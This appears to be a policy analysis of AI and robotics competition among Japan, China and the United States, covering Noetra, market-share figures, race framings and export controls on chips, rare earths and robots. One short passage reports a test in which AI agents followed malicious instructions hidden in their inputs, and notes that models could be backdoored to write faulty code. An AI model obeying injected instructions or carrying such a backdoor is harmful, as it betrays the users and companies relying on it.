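A Japanese model may not have to match the best foreign ones. A factory that wants protection against losing its foreign supplier can accept a model that is a year or two behind, provided it is reliable. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, might give Japan the same protection more cheaply. A company that used one would still depend on foreigners for improvements, and might worry about flaws it couldn't find. But an old model that works could be enough for years on a production line that rarely changes.

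Noetra also still depends on American hardware. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls the arrangement "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". The criticism is fair, but losing access to new processors is less urgent than losing access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre, because Noetra could keep using the processors it already had.

NEDO, the funding agency, says Noetra will release its trained parameters within Japan. A separate industry group, AIRoA, is developing a model for robots and plans to open-source a trial version around June 2027. That is well before Noetra's model for images and video is due, so AIRoA will probably have to start from another model.

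### Why the robot makers are hedging

Fanuc and Yaskawa make most of their money from robots and other factory equipment that customers expect to run for years without trouble. They therefore have better reason to add AI to arms that already sell than to rush out an unreliable humanoid. Yaskawa, for example, has sold the Motoman Next, an arm with its own AI computer, since 2023.

Their caution also discourages new ventures. McKinsey argues that Japanese companies hold plenty of cash but invest little of it in new kinds of business, partly because they fear that a failure would damage their reputation. A start-up such as Unitree could sell unfinished robots to research laboratories and improve them afterwards, but a carmaker would be less forgiving if Fanuc did the same.

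Investing in Noetra lets these companies share the cost of software that none of them wants to develop alone. Fanuc confirmed its investment in July 2026. But according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026), Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki, Sony and SoftBank also intend to join a group around Nvidia that is developing open models for robots. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that has also invested in Noetra, plans to release its own model in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release*.

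Each company is behaving reasonably, but Noetra may suffer for it. Its main advantage over foreign laboratories would be data from Japanese factories, but its investors compete with one another. The most useful records might include a manufacturer's best trade secrets. If every company contributes only what it doesn't mind a rival learning, Noetra could be short of good data despite having 44 investors.

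### How a parts maker can profit whoever wins

A robot needs gears and motors whether it runs OpenAI's model or Alibaba's. Unitree's G1 humanoid has 29 joints, about as many as five typical factory arms with six joints each. If humanoids sell in large numbers, a company such as Harmonic Drive could do very well whichever robot maker comes out ahead.

This works only while the winners buy Japanese parts. Chinese suppliers are improving, and McKinsey expects simple gearboxes and motors to become cheap commodities. It advises Japanese companies to sell "smart joints" instead. These would combine the motor, gears, sensors and a small computer in one sealed unit that could warn of a fault before the joint failed. Such a unit could save a robot maker design time and would make it harder to switch suppliers.

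McKinsey also suggests that sensor makers sell units that both sense and control the robot's actions, and that keep a tamper-proof log of each command and the sensor readings that followed. The log would help find faults and settle who is liable for accidents. It might also help an inspector check whether somebody had misused a robot.

Parts makers gain most when both the United States and China buy from them. They would therefore lose if Japan helped keep robot technology from China, as Cheung proposed. China could also retaliate, and it has already restricted exports of rare earths and other dual-use goods to some Japanese companies. A shared ban on arming commercial robots would cost the parts makers much less, since very few of their joints would go into armed robots.

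### SoftBank's several bets

SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications company that helped found Noetra, says it will also provide computing infrastructure for the project, so it could earn money as a supplier even if its shares in Noetra turned out to be worth little.

Its parent, SoftBank Group, has committed much larger sums. In October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company, for about $5.4 billion, and expected to complete the purchase in mid-to-late 2026. The price is nearly as much as the government's maximum support for Noetra over five years. ABB, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Germany's Kuka have long been the four best-known makers of factory arms, and Kuka already has a Chinese owner. The purchase would give SoftBank factory customers and engineers who know how to keep robots running, neither of which it could acquire quickly on its own.

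SoftBank Group is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. It could combine OpenAI's models with ABB's arms and let Noetra serve customers who insist on Japanese AI. This may be good for SoftBank, but it wouldn't necessarily help Japan keep its robot industry at home, because ABB's factories and developers are mostly abroad. SoftBank has also pulled back from robotics before, when it stopped making its humanoid, Pepper, and sold control of Boston Dynamics in 2021.

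### Can Japan be a third pole?

The government wants Japan to become a "third pole" (第三極) alongside the United States and China. At Noetra's launch, Tamba similarly offered the world a third option, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

Sceptics can point to a humanoid conference in Tokyo where Chinese robots outnumbered Japanese ones by about three to one. humanoid.guide's *Chinese humanoid robots put Japan on back foot in Tokyo* reports that some Japanese exhibitors used Chinese robots in their own demonstrations. Shuichi Nagao of Omakase Robotics said there that big Japanese companies were "still looking for use cases for humanoids" while the Chinese were already mass-producing them. In July, the Cabinet Office (2026) prepared a table of nine well-known humanoids, of which five were American, three Chinese, one Norwegian and none Japanese.

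The robots on display at an exhibition are fairly good evidence of what a company can buy now at a reasonable price, but weak evidence of which robots work best. If Japanese developers learn on Chinese robots, they will write their software for those robots, and Chinese makers may learn from their complaints.

This matters more for Japan's target of winning 30% of the world market than for its target of putting 10 million robots to work. Many of the 10 million could come from China, and Japan's nursing homes might be glad of the lower prices, but Chinese robots wouldn't add to Japan's market share. If officials insist that subsidised buyers choose Japanese robots, they may help the industry but hurt the workplaces that are short of staff.

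Japan has several strengths. McKinsey believes Japanese suppliers could provide almost every part of a humanoid robot. Japanese companies are also good at making parts from many suppliers work well together, and their reputation for safety should help in hospitals and care homes. Tetsuya Ogata, a professor at Waseda University, wants Japanese and foreign partners to share robot data in a common system. Such a system might attract countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China, but it would require openness that Noetra's investors may be reluctant to offer.

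Japan therefore has a good chance of remaining an indispensable supplier of parts and becoming very good at using robots, but a much smaller chance of leading in the models that control them. A 30% share of the world market looks too ambitious, since Japanese companies had less than 12% of the service robot market in 2022 and have few general-purpose robots on sale.

Japan could be useful in talks about restraint, even though it is a smaller competitor than the United States or China. Both countries buy its robot parts, and it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on rules for advanced AI, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023. But Japan is an American ally, not a neutral broker, and its government promises robot makers steady orders in fields including defence. Companies that come to rely on defence orders will have more to lose from limits on military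 robots than Japanese parts makers do today.

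## Who is ahead, and are they running the same race?

China has by far the most industrial robots at work, American laboratories have the best AI models, and Japanese companies probably still earn more from industrial robots than anyone else. Which lead matters most depends on what the countries are competing for, and they may not be competing for the same thing.

### The figures

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) collects its figures from robot suppliers and national associations, so they are the most reliable in this comparison. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gives the number of robots in use in 2024, and the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives the number installed in 2025. The New York Times published each country's share of production in 2024, using data the IFR had not released, and TechNode's *China installed nearly 300,000 industrial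 robots in 2024* (2025) repeats the Chinese figure.

The figures on AI are rougher. Stanford University's AI Index adds up private funding rounds. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests and works out how long Chinese models take to match American ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates each country's share of computing power from a list of about 500 machines, which account for only part of the world's total.

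| Measure | United States | China | Japan | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | about 390,000 | about 2,030,000 | about 450,000 | 2024, Müller |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | almost 38,500 | 354,000 | 36,219 | 2025, IFR |
| Share of world production of industrial robots | no figure | about 33% | 29% | 2024, TechNode (China), New York Times (Japan) |
| Humanoids sold by major companies | 450 | 12,868 | no major seller | 2025, ITIF |
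| Best AI models, by combined test scores | in the lead | about 7 months behind on average | no frontier model | 2023–2025, Epoch AI |
| Share of AI supercomputing power | about 75% | about 15% | very small | Early 2025, Pilz and colleagues |
| Private investment in AI | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | about $0.9 billion | 2024, AI Index |
| Example of a large funding round for a robot start-up | Figure, over $1 billion | Unitree, $140–170 million | Mujin, about $240 million | 2025, METI |

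China's lead in factory robots is still growing. In 2025 it installed nine times as many as the United States and 59% of the world total. After subtracting retired machines, it probably had about 2.3 million in operation by the end of that year. Japan installed 19% fewer than the year before and fell behind the United States. However, Chinese makers' installations at home rose by 15% while the whole market there rose by 20%, so foreign suppliers' installations in China grew faster, by about 27%.

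China looks much less advanced when we count robots per worker. Müller gave it 567 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2024, ahead of Japan's 446. The International Federation of Robotics has since cut the Chinese figure to 166, about half the American figure of 307. The two Chinese figures must use different counts of workers, because 567 implies about 36 million and 166 implies about 122 million. China has over 100 million manufacturing workers, so the lower figure is more believable. This low robot density helps explain why Beijing wants so many more robots.

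The investment figures understate China's spending because they leave out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. Money raised is also a poor guide to robots sold. METI used its examples to show how far Japanese start-ups lag behind, but one of those start-ups, the warehouse-robot maker Mujin, raised more in its round than Unitree did. Unitree still outsold every other humanoid maker on ITIF's list that year.

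### Why Japan has both 70% and 29%

Japanese officials often say that Japan has about 70% of the world market for industrial robots. That figure is hard to reconcile with Japan's 29% share of production because the two measure different things.

The 70% is rounded from METI's 65.9% for 2022, which is a share of sales in yen by company nationality. The IFR's share goes by factory location, so a robot that Yaskawa builds in China would count as Chinese there but as Japanese in METI's figure. IFR's *Robot Installations in Japan up by 9%* gave Japan 46% for 2022. Since the year is the same, the 20-point gap must come from the definitions. Japanese companies make many robots abroad, and the robots they sell may also be more expensive than average.

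Japan's decline since 2022 is real, though. By the IFR's measure, its share fell to 38% in 2023 (*Record 435,000 robots now working in Japan's factories*, 2024) and then to 29% in 2024. China's share rose from a quarter to a third in 2024, overtaking Japan's for the first time.

Japan's AI robotics strategy, revised in May 2026, still gives Japanese companies a share of about 70%, now dated 2024. This must be a share of revenue, or of a narrower market centred on the carmakers and chip factories that the strategy mentions, because it is too high to be a share of all robots sold. Chinese makers supplied 57% of the 295,000 robots installed in China that year, or about 168,000. That was at least 31% of the 542,000 installed worldwide, which leaves at most 69% for everyone else, including ABB and the South Koreans. The 70% is a reasonable measure of how well Japanese companies are doing, but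 the 29% is more useful to a government worried about where its robots come from in a crisis.

American companies are nearly absent by either measure. METI gives them 0.5% of industrial robot sales in 2022.

### Counting humanoids

Published figures for China's share of the humanoid market range from 74% to about 90%. ITIF gives the higher figure for all Chinese companies in 2025. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) gives the lower figure for only five of them: Unitree, AgiBot, Leju, Booster and UBTech. China has more than 150 humanoid companies, so the rest could easily account for the difference.

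The figures behind the 90% and 74% shares are not fully consistent. ITIF's sales figures for Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech add up to 11,668. If its 12,868 Chinese robots are 90% of the world total, that total is about 14,300 and those three companies have 82% of it, so the 74% must come from a larger total or a different period. A larger total is quite possible, since Economic Information Daily put Chinese shipments in 2025 at about 17,000. Analysts also disagree about whether a human-shaped torso on wheels is a humanoid, and some count sales while others count production.

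A few thousand robots either way wouldn't change who sells the most. But sales are a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do. A humanoid that a university buys for experiments counts the same as one that works two shifts a day in a battery plant. Unitree has sold its robots mainly to laboratories and for shows, and most humanoids in factories are still on trial. For every humanoid the major Chinese companies sold in 2025, China installed about 27 industrial robots, presumably nearly all for commercial work.

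China's industry ministry expects the country to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, six to eight times as many as in 2025. If it does, Chinese companies will get cheaper parts and a lot of practice building humanoids. They already have a price advantage. Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning at Adelaide University, says a buyer in China can get a humanoid for $5,000, while people struggle to buy similar American technology even at four to five times the price. We can't tell who leads in useful humanoids without knowing how many hours they work without help, and companies rarely publish that.

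### A race to invent or a race to adopt

Many people in Washington describe AI as a race that a country wins by being the first to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. President Trump's order of September 2026 then made "super intelligence" the government's term.

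Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than whether it leads in developing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which improve work in nearly every industry but take decades to spread. Germany led in much of the science behind the new industries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use machines across its economy. Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s didn't make it the leading economic power either, because American companies adopted computers more widely.

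Adoption can matter more than having the best model. Suppose an excellent AI system makes a factory 20% more productive, but only 10% of a country's factories use it. The country's factory output rises by 2%. A system half as good, used in 60% of factories, would raise it by 6%.

On this view Beijing is in the more important race. The State Council's AI Plus targets concern how many people and companies use AI, and the June 2026 campaign put robots into workplaces before they were good at the work. The International Federation of Robotics likewise reads the Five-Year Plan as placing AI's main value in its use by business and industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu warned in the New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind a rival that was using the AI it already had.

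Ding himself argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The revised figure of 166 robots per 10,000 workers gives his argument some support, because it suggests that automation has reached less of Chinese industry than the total of two million robots implies. The contrast with Washington is also overstated, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for wider use of AI and more exports as well as better models, and American companies need customers to pay for their data centres.

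Japan has chosen a third race, betting that success in robots will depend less on "scale", meaning internet data and computing power, than on combining models with reliable machines and improving both through use in workplaces. In its robotics strategy, the government admits that the country is behind where scale is decisive. It also warns that failure in AI robots could eventually damage Japan's position in ordinary industrial ones. Companies are acting on a similar view. Digital Today's *Japan manufacturers team up with Google, Nvidia* quotes Kenichiro Abe, a managing executive officer at Fanuc, on why the company uses several firms' AI systems: "There were limits to building the entire AI ecosystem on our own."

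### Chinese laboratories want general AI too

The contrast between a practical China and a visionary America describes the two governments better than their companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said repeatedly that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual aim. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

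The Chinese leadership has shown some interest as well. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any chatbot. Beijing's city government has supported an institute for general AI since 2020. None of this amounts to a national crash programme, but a published plan with adoption targets doesn't rule one out.

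Chips may explain part of the difference. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China has about 15% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data and the United States has 75%, so China has good reason to emphasise applications, whatever it would do with more computing power. If China's supply of chips improved and its laboratories used most of the new ones to train larger models, the adoption strategy would look like a response to scarcity. If the chips went mainly into serving factories and phones, Ding's distinction would hold up better.

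I think the companies in both countries are in much the same race, and the two governments are emphasising different parts of it.

### Could the best AI decide robotics as well?

Ding's historical cases involve technologies, such as electricity, that people had to develop and install themselves. AI may be different because it can help with research, including research on robots.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, describe how AI might lead to rapid industrial growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI systems better than human experts would direct human workers, for example by telling a novice through an earpiece how to assemble a machine. The workers would build robots, which would gradually take over the physical work, including building more robots. Output could then grow much faster than it has in any economy so far. If this is right, a country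 that led in AI could overcome a weak position in robots, and the number of robot arms in factories today would matter little.

The software half of this argument looks fairly strong given the 2026 results, in which newer general models made the same robot arms much more capable within months.

The other half is weaker, because robots also need gears, magnets and factories. Even Tesla's Californian line, most of which is already installed, may need a year or more to reach full production. If Chinese laboratories catch up with a new American model in about seven months and publish the result, Chinese robot makers could have a similar model before the American line reached full production. They would also have many more suppliers nearby. An American lead in AI would decide the robot contest only if it lasted longer than it takes to build the machines, or if AI made manufacturing much faster.

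The second possibility is worth taking seriously because AI progress has repeatedly beaten expectations. But even if an AI can design a gear factory, the concrete still needs time to set and the grinding machines still have to be delivered, many of the best from Japan and Germany. For the next few years, better AI will probably help whoever can put it into the most machines. That may well be China, even if an American laboratory builds the model first.

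### How much of the race is talk?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. American companies and officials had nevertheless cited such a race as a reason to build faster and regulate less. He warned that this claim could become self-fulfilling. If Washington calls AI decisive and restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, Beijing may conclude that AI really is decisive and invest more. Americans can then cite that investment as proof that they were right.

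Americans have feared falling behind a rival before. Fears of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped justify a much larger American programme, and in the late 1950s American politicians campaigned on a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

One reply is that China's ambition predates both chatbots and the chip controls of 2022. In 2017, the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is good evidence of a contest over AI in general, but much weaker evidence of the race to superintelligence that Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes.

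In *Situational Awareness* (2024), by contrast, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to make an all-out effort to build superintelligence once they understand what it could do, using stolen American research and a great deal of new electricity. If he is right, what Beijing wants today is a poor guide to what it will want later. His warning is fair but hard to test, because any lack of interest can be explained by saying that China's leaders haven't understood yet, while any interest can be taken as evidence that the race has begun.

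A third reply is that talk helped to start the race but better talk couldn't stop it. Investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars, and DeepSeek and Alibaba won't drop their goals just because American officials soften their language. I find this the most convincing of the three replies. It is also compatible with much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because exaggerated claims about the other side can still make a real rivalry worse.

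The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the Politburo discussed general AI the following April. The timing makes it hard to tell whether Chinese leaders were responding to the export controls, to ChatGPT or to both.

### What each answer means for restraint

If the United States mainly wants superintelligence and China mainly wants AI in its factories, a ceiling on the size of training runs would hinder China fairly little and the United States a lot. Limits on making or arming robots would do the opposite. The two could in principle trade, with the United States accepting slower work on frontier models and China accepting restrictions on robots that it could produce in huge numbers. But nobody knows what limits on robots would be a fair exchange for a given limit on training runs. American officials would also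 be suspicious of a ceiling that China accepted too easily.

If the United States and China both want superintelligence, they can at least accept the same limit, measured in the same units. The terms of an agreement would be simpler, but each side would have more to lose. The Americans would fear giving up a lead of some months, and the Chinese would fear a rule that kept them in second place.

If having the best AI will soon determine who leads in robotics too, a limit on frontier models would also hold back China's industrial plans, and accepting one would no longer be a small concession for Beijing. A treaty that covered only robots would then quickly become outdated.

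If talk is driving much of the race, governments could start by telling each other what they are and are not trying to build, and by no longer presenting guesses about the other side as facts. These steps would do little harm even if Ó hÉigeartaigh turned out to be wrong, whereas a country that slowed down alone because it trusted him would be taking a large risk.

Japan would give up the least under a ceiling on frontier models, because it isn't close to that ceiling and its companies would have more time to catch up. Armed commercial robots are dangerous whether or not anyone is racing to superintelligence, so a ban on arming them doesn't depend on settling these arguments.

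The prospects for a ceiling on frontier AI depend on whether the countries are running the same race, and the answer may change. Chinese laboratories already want general AI, and their government could adopt that goal as chips become easier to get or as American models show what is possible. A limit that would require Beijing to give up little today could be much harder for it to accept in a few years.

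## How have the three turned their dependence on one another into pressure?

China needs American chips and Japanese chip-making machines, and American and Japanese manufacturers need Chinese rare earths. Since 2022 each of the three governments has restricted something the others would struggle to replace. The early restrictions covered chips, and by the end of 2026 they also covered finished robots, rented computing power and the software that trains robots to walk.

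### American chips: from a ban to a fee

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused to grant one. Its stated reason was military, since chips that train a chatbot can also help design weapons. Nvidia then made slightly slower chips for China that fell outside the rule. A year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits to cover those too. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, it also began requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary abroad.

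The controls have also loosened at times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports that this may have let Nvidia's best processors reach Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance to close the gap.

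For somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, Washington replaced the ban with conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal in January and introduced case-by-case review. The terms in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff, introduced in the same week, on chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. A tariff raises money but doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, so the arrangement weakened the claim that the ban was about security.

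### Japan's controls on chip-making machines

An American ban on chips would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own. In July 2023, after pressure from Washington, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment. Japan's economy ministry said it wanted to prevent military use of the equipment. It did not name China, but it kept the export process much simpler for 42 friendly countries and regions.

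Chinese chipmakers bought large quantities of older equipment instead. By early 2024, about half of Japan's exports of chip-making machines were going to China. The controls probably limited how advanced China's new factories could be, but they did little to limit their number, and Japanese suppliers profited from the surge in demand.

Washington still wants more from Japan. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to compel Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions. Japan has also extended its export controls to machine tools, under new rules that took effect in August 2026, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. Machine tools cut precision gears and screws, so controls on them could affect Chinese robot makers more directly than controls on chip equipment do.

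### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China found its own means of pressure in April 2025. Two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, citing national security. Elon Musk told investors that month that the magnet shortage had affected Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, and that Chinese officials wanted an assurance that the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes. Suzuki reportedly paused production of its Swift car in Japan because of a parts shortage, even though the dispute was between Beijing and Washington.

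On 9 October 2025 China went much further, with six announcements. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, they covered items including lithium batteries, graphite for batteries, very hard materials, and the equipment and know-how for processing rare earths. They also applied to goods made abroad. A batch of Japanese magnets worth $1,000 could need a Chinese licence if it contained a dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths. Beijing was copying the United States, which had long applied similar rules to foreign goods made with American technology. Han Kun sees the announcements partly as a response to recent American measures and partly as the completion of a control system that China had been building for years.

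Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept those from April. The United States suspended a rule from September that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. That suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Each side had paused a threat it had made only weeks earlier but kept its older restrictions.

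### China's measures against Japan

Japan had a separate dispute with China. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces and to anyone whose work would strengthen them. By early July, according to Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, China's commerce ministry had put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, which bars them from receiving dual-use goods, and 20 more on a watch list, which brings closer checks.

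Beijing uses the same list against American companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names Aveox, an electric motor maker, among the ten added in June 2026.

Such lists can affect companies that aren't on them. The same type of magnet can go into a factory arm or a missile, so a Chinese exporter unsure where a shipment will end up may decide not to send it. A Japanese robot maker that accepts the defence orders its government has promised may find Chinese magnets harder to buy for the rest of its business.

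### The American ban on new foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that it considers a security threat and won't approve. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that this effectively bars companies from importing or selling new models. The FCC acted on a finding by national security officials that connected robots could be a cybersecurity risk and that relying on foreign ones could expose American supply chains to disruption.

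According to the law firm Sidley (2026), the definition requires that the machine move over the ground, work at a distance from its operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). It must also have a sensor, controlling software and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. Humanoids and robot dogs qualify, as do many simpler machines. An industry insider told Yicai (2026) that the best Chinese robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers probably qualify too.

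Although officials had China in mind, the ban applies to robots from every foreign country. A new Japanese humanoid or Swiss inspection robot needs conditional approval from the Department of War to be exempted. But the ban doesn't cover factory arms, Japan's most important robot export, because they are bolted to the floor and don't move over the ground.

Even American companies' robots could count as foreign. Sidley explains that the classification depends on the cost of a robot's domestic components, and that parts from allied countries get no special treatment. The test comes from American procurement law, which generally requires domestic components to make up over 65% of the total component cost. Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts for an Optimus built with Chinese suppliers cost $46,000. If the FCC applies the 65% threshold, foreign parts could account for no more than about $16,000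 of that. A humanoid assembled in California from mostly Chinese joints could therefore count as foreign. Foreign joints and batteries sold on their own remain legal.

The immediate effect is limited. Quartz (2026) reports that robots already bought, models already approved and sales to the federal government are all exempt. The Chinese law firm Han Kun adds that owners of approved models can keep receiving some software updates until at least the start of 2029. But robots change quickly, and a company that can sell only its 2026 models will soon have little that buyers want. Exempting federal sales looks odd for a security measure. Six days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, which would close part of that exemption if the Senate agrees.

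According to Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026), American manufacturers had spent months lobbying for action, while Chinese robots in the United States were used almost entirely for entertainment and research. The ban may hurt research most. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) notes that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop embodied AI. If they have to pay several times as much for an American robot, they will have fewer to experiment on.

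Beijing accused Washington of protectionism and, according to Han Kun, answered with four countermeasures, including its first national security investigation of foreign trade.

### Rented chips and the Nvidia affair

Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips can rent them. Engineers in Hangzhou can, for example, use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. American controls covered the physical shipment of chips, and Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, warned that they did not apply to remote access. The House passed his bill to change this, but the administration acted only after a scandal.

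The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether chips had been diverted to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts the reported deals between the two companies at $12 billion.

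In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing denies it. According to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), reports of a second affair, with an employee, added to the calls for Jensen Huang to resign, which he did on 12 November. The Justice Department, which now leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, has not publicly alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia.

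Four days later the administration published a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. BIS normally writes its own rules, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries a "significant volume" of computing. It also requires a licence to sell these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. Officials say the rules are meant to prevent weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips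 to recommend products and posts. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar processing power. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough chips to run experiments and serve customers, but not to train a frontier model.

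The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, as they would have to be for a large training run. A laboratory therefore couldn't avoid the limit on such a run by keeping each data centre below it, but it could still use separate data centres to answer questions from a chatbot's users.

The rule has already affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled after the rule. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The controls were clearly leaking, but buyers who went to this much trouble must also have found Chinese chips a poor substitute.

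### Chinese models on American computers

American officials also worry about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the practice. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the report's examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen consider the models a security risk that would take years to remove. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

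Some of the risk is real. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average twelve times as likely to do so as those built on American frontier models. A developer could also train a model to write faulty code in certain circumstances, which a buyer would find hard to detect by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the model.

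But Beijing can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, so open weights give it much less leverage than magnets do. The chairmen's proposal to keep the models out of power stations and federal contracts is easier to defend than a general ban, which would be very hard to enforce and would raise costs for every start-up that uses the models.

Washington has also tried to restrict access to American models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, and by early July it had withdrawn an export order on Anthropic's core models. The reversal suggests that the government hasn't decided how to treat models as exports.

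### What Announcement No. 63 covers

On 30 November 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration published Announcement No. 63, which from 29 December requires licences to export certain legged robots, their joints, and related software and know-how. The announcement distinguishes robots that walk on feet from robots with wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot needs a licence if it meets any of seven thresholds.

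| Property | Robot with feet | Robot with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more with battery, at rated load, or 65 kg or more without battery | Same |
| Temperatures at which it works stably | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Two-way radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
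| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

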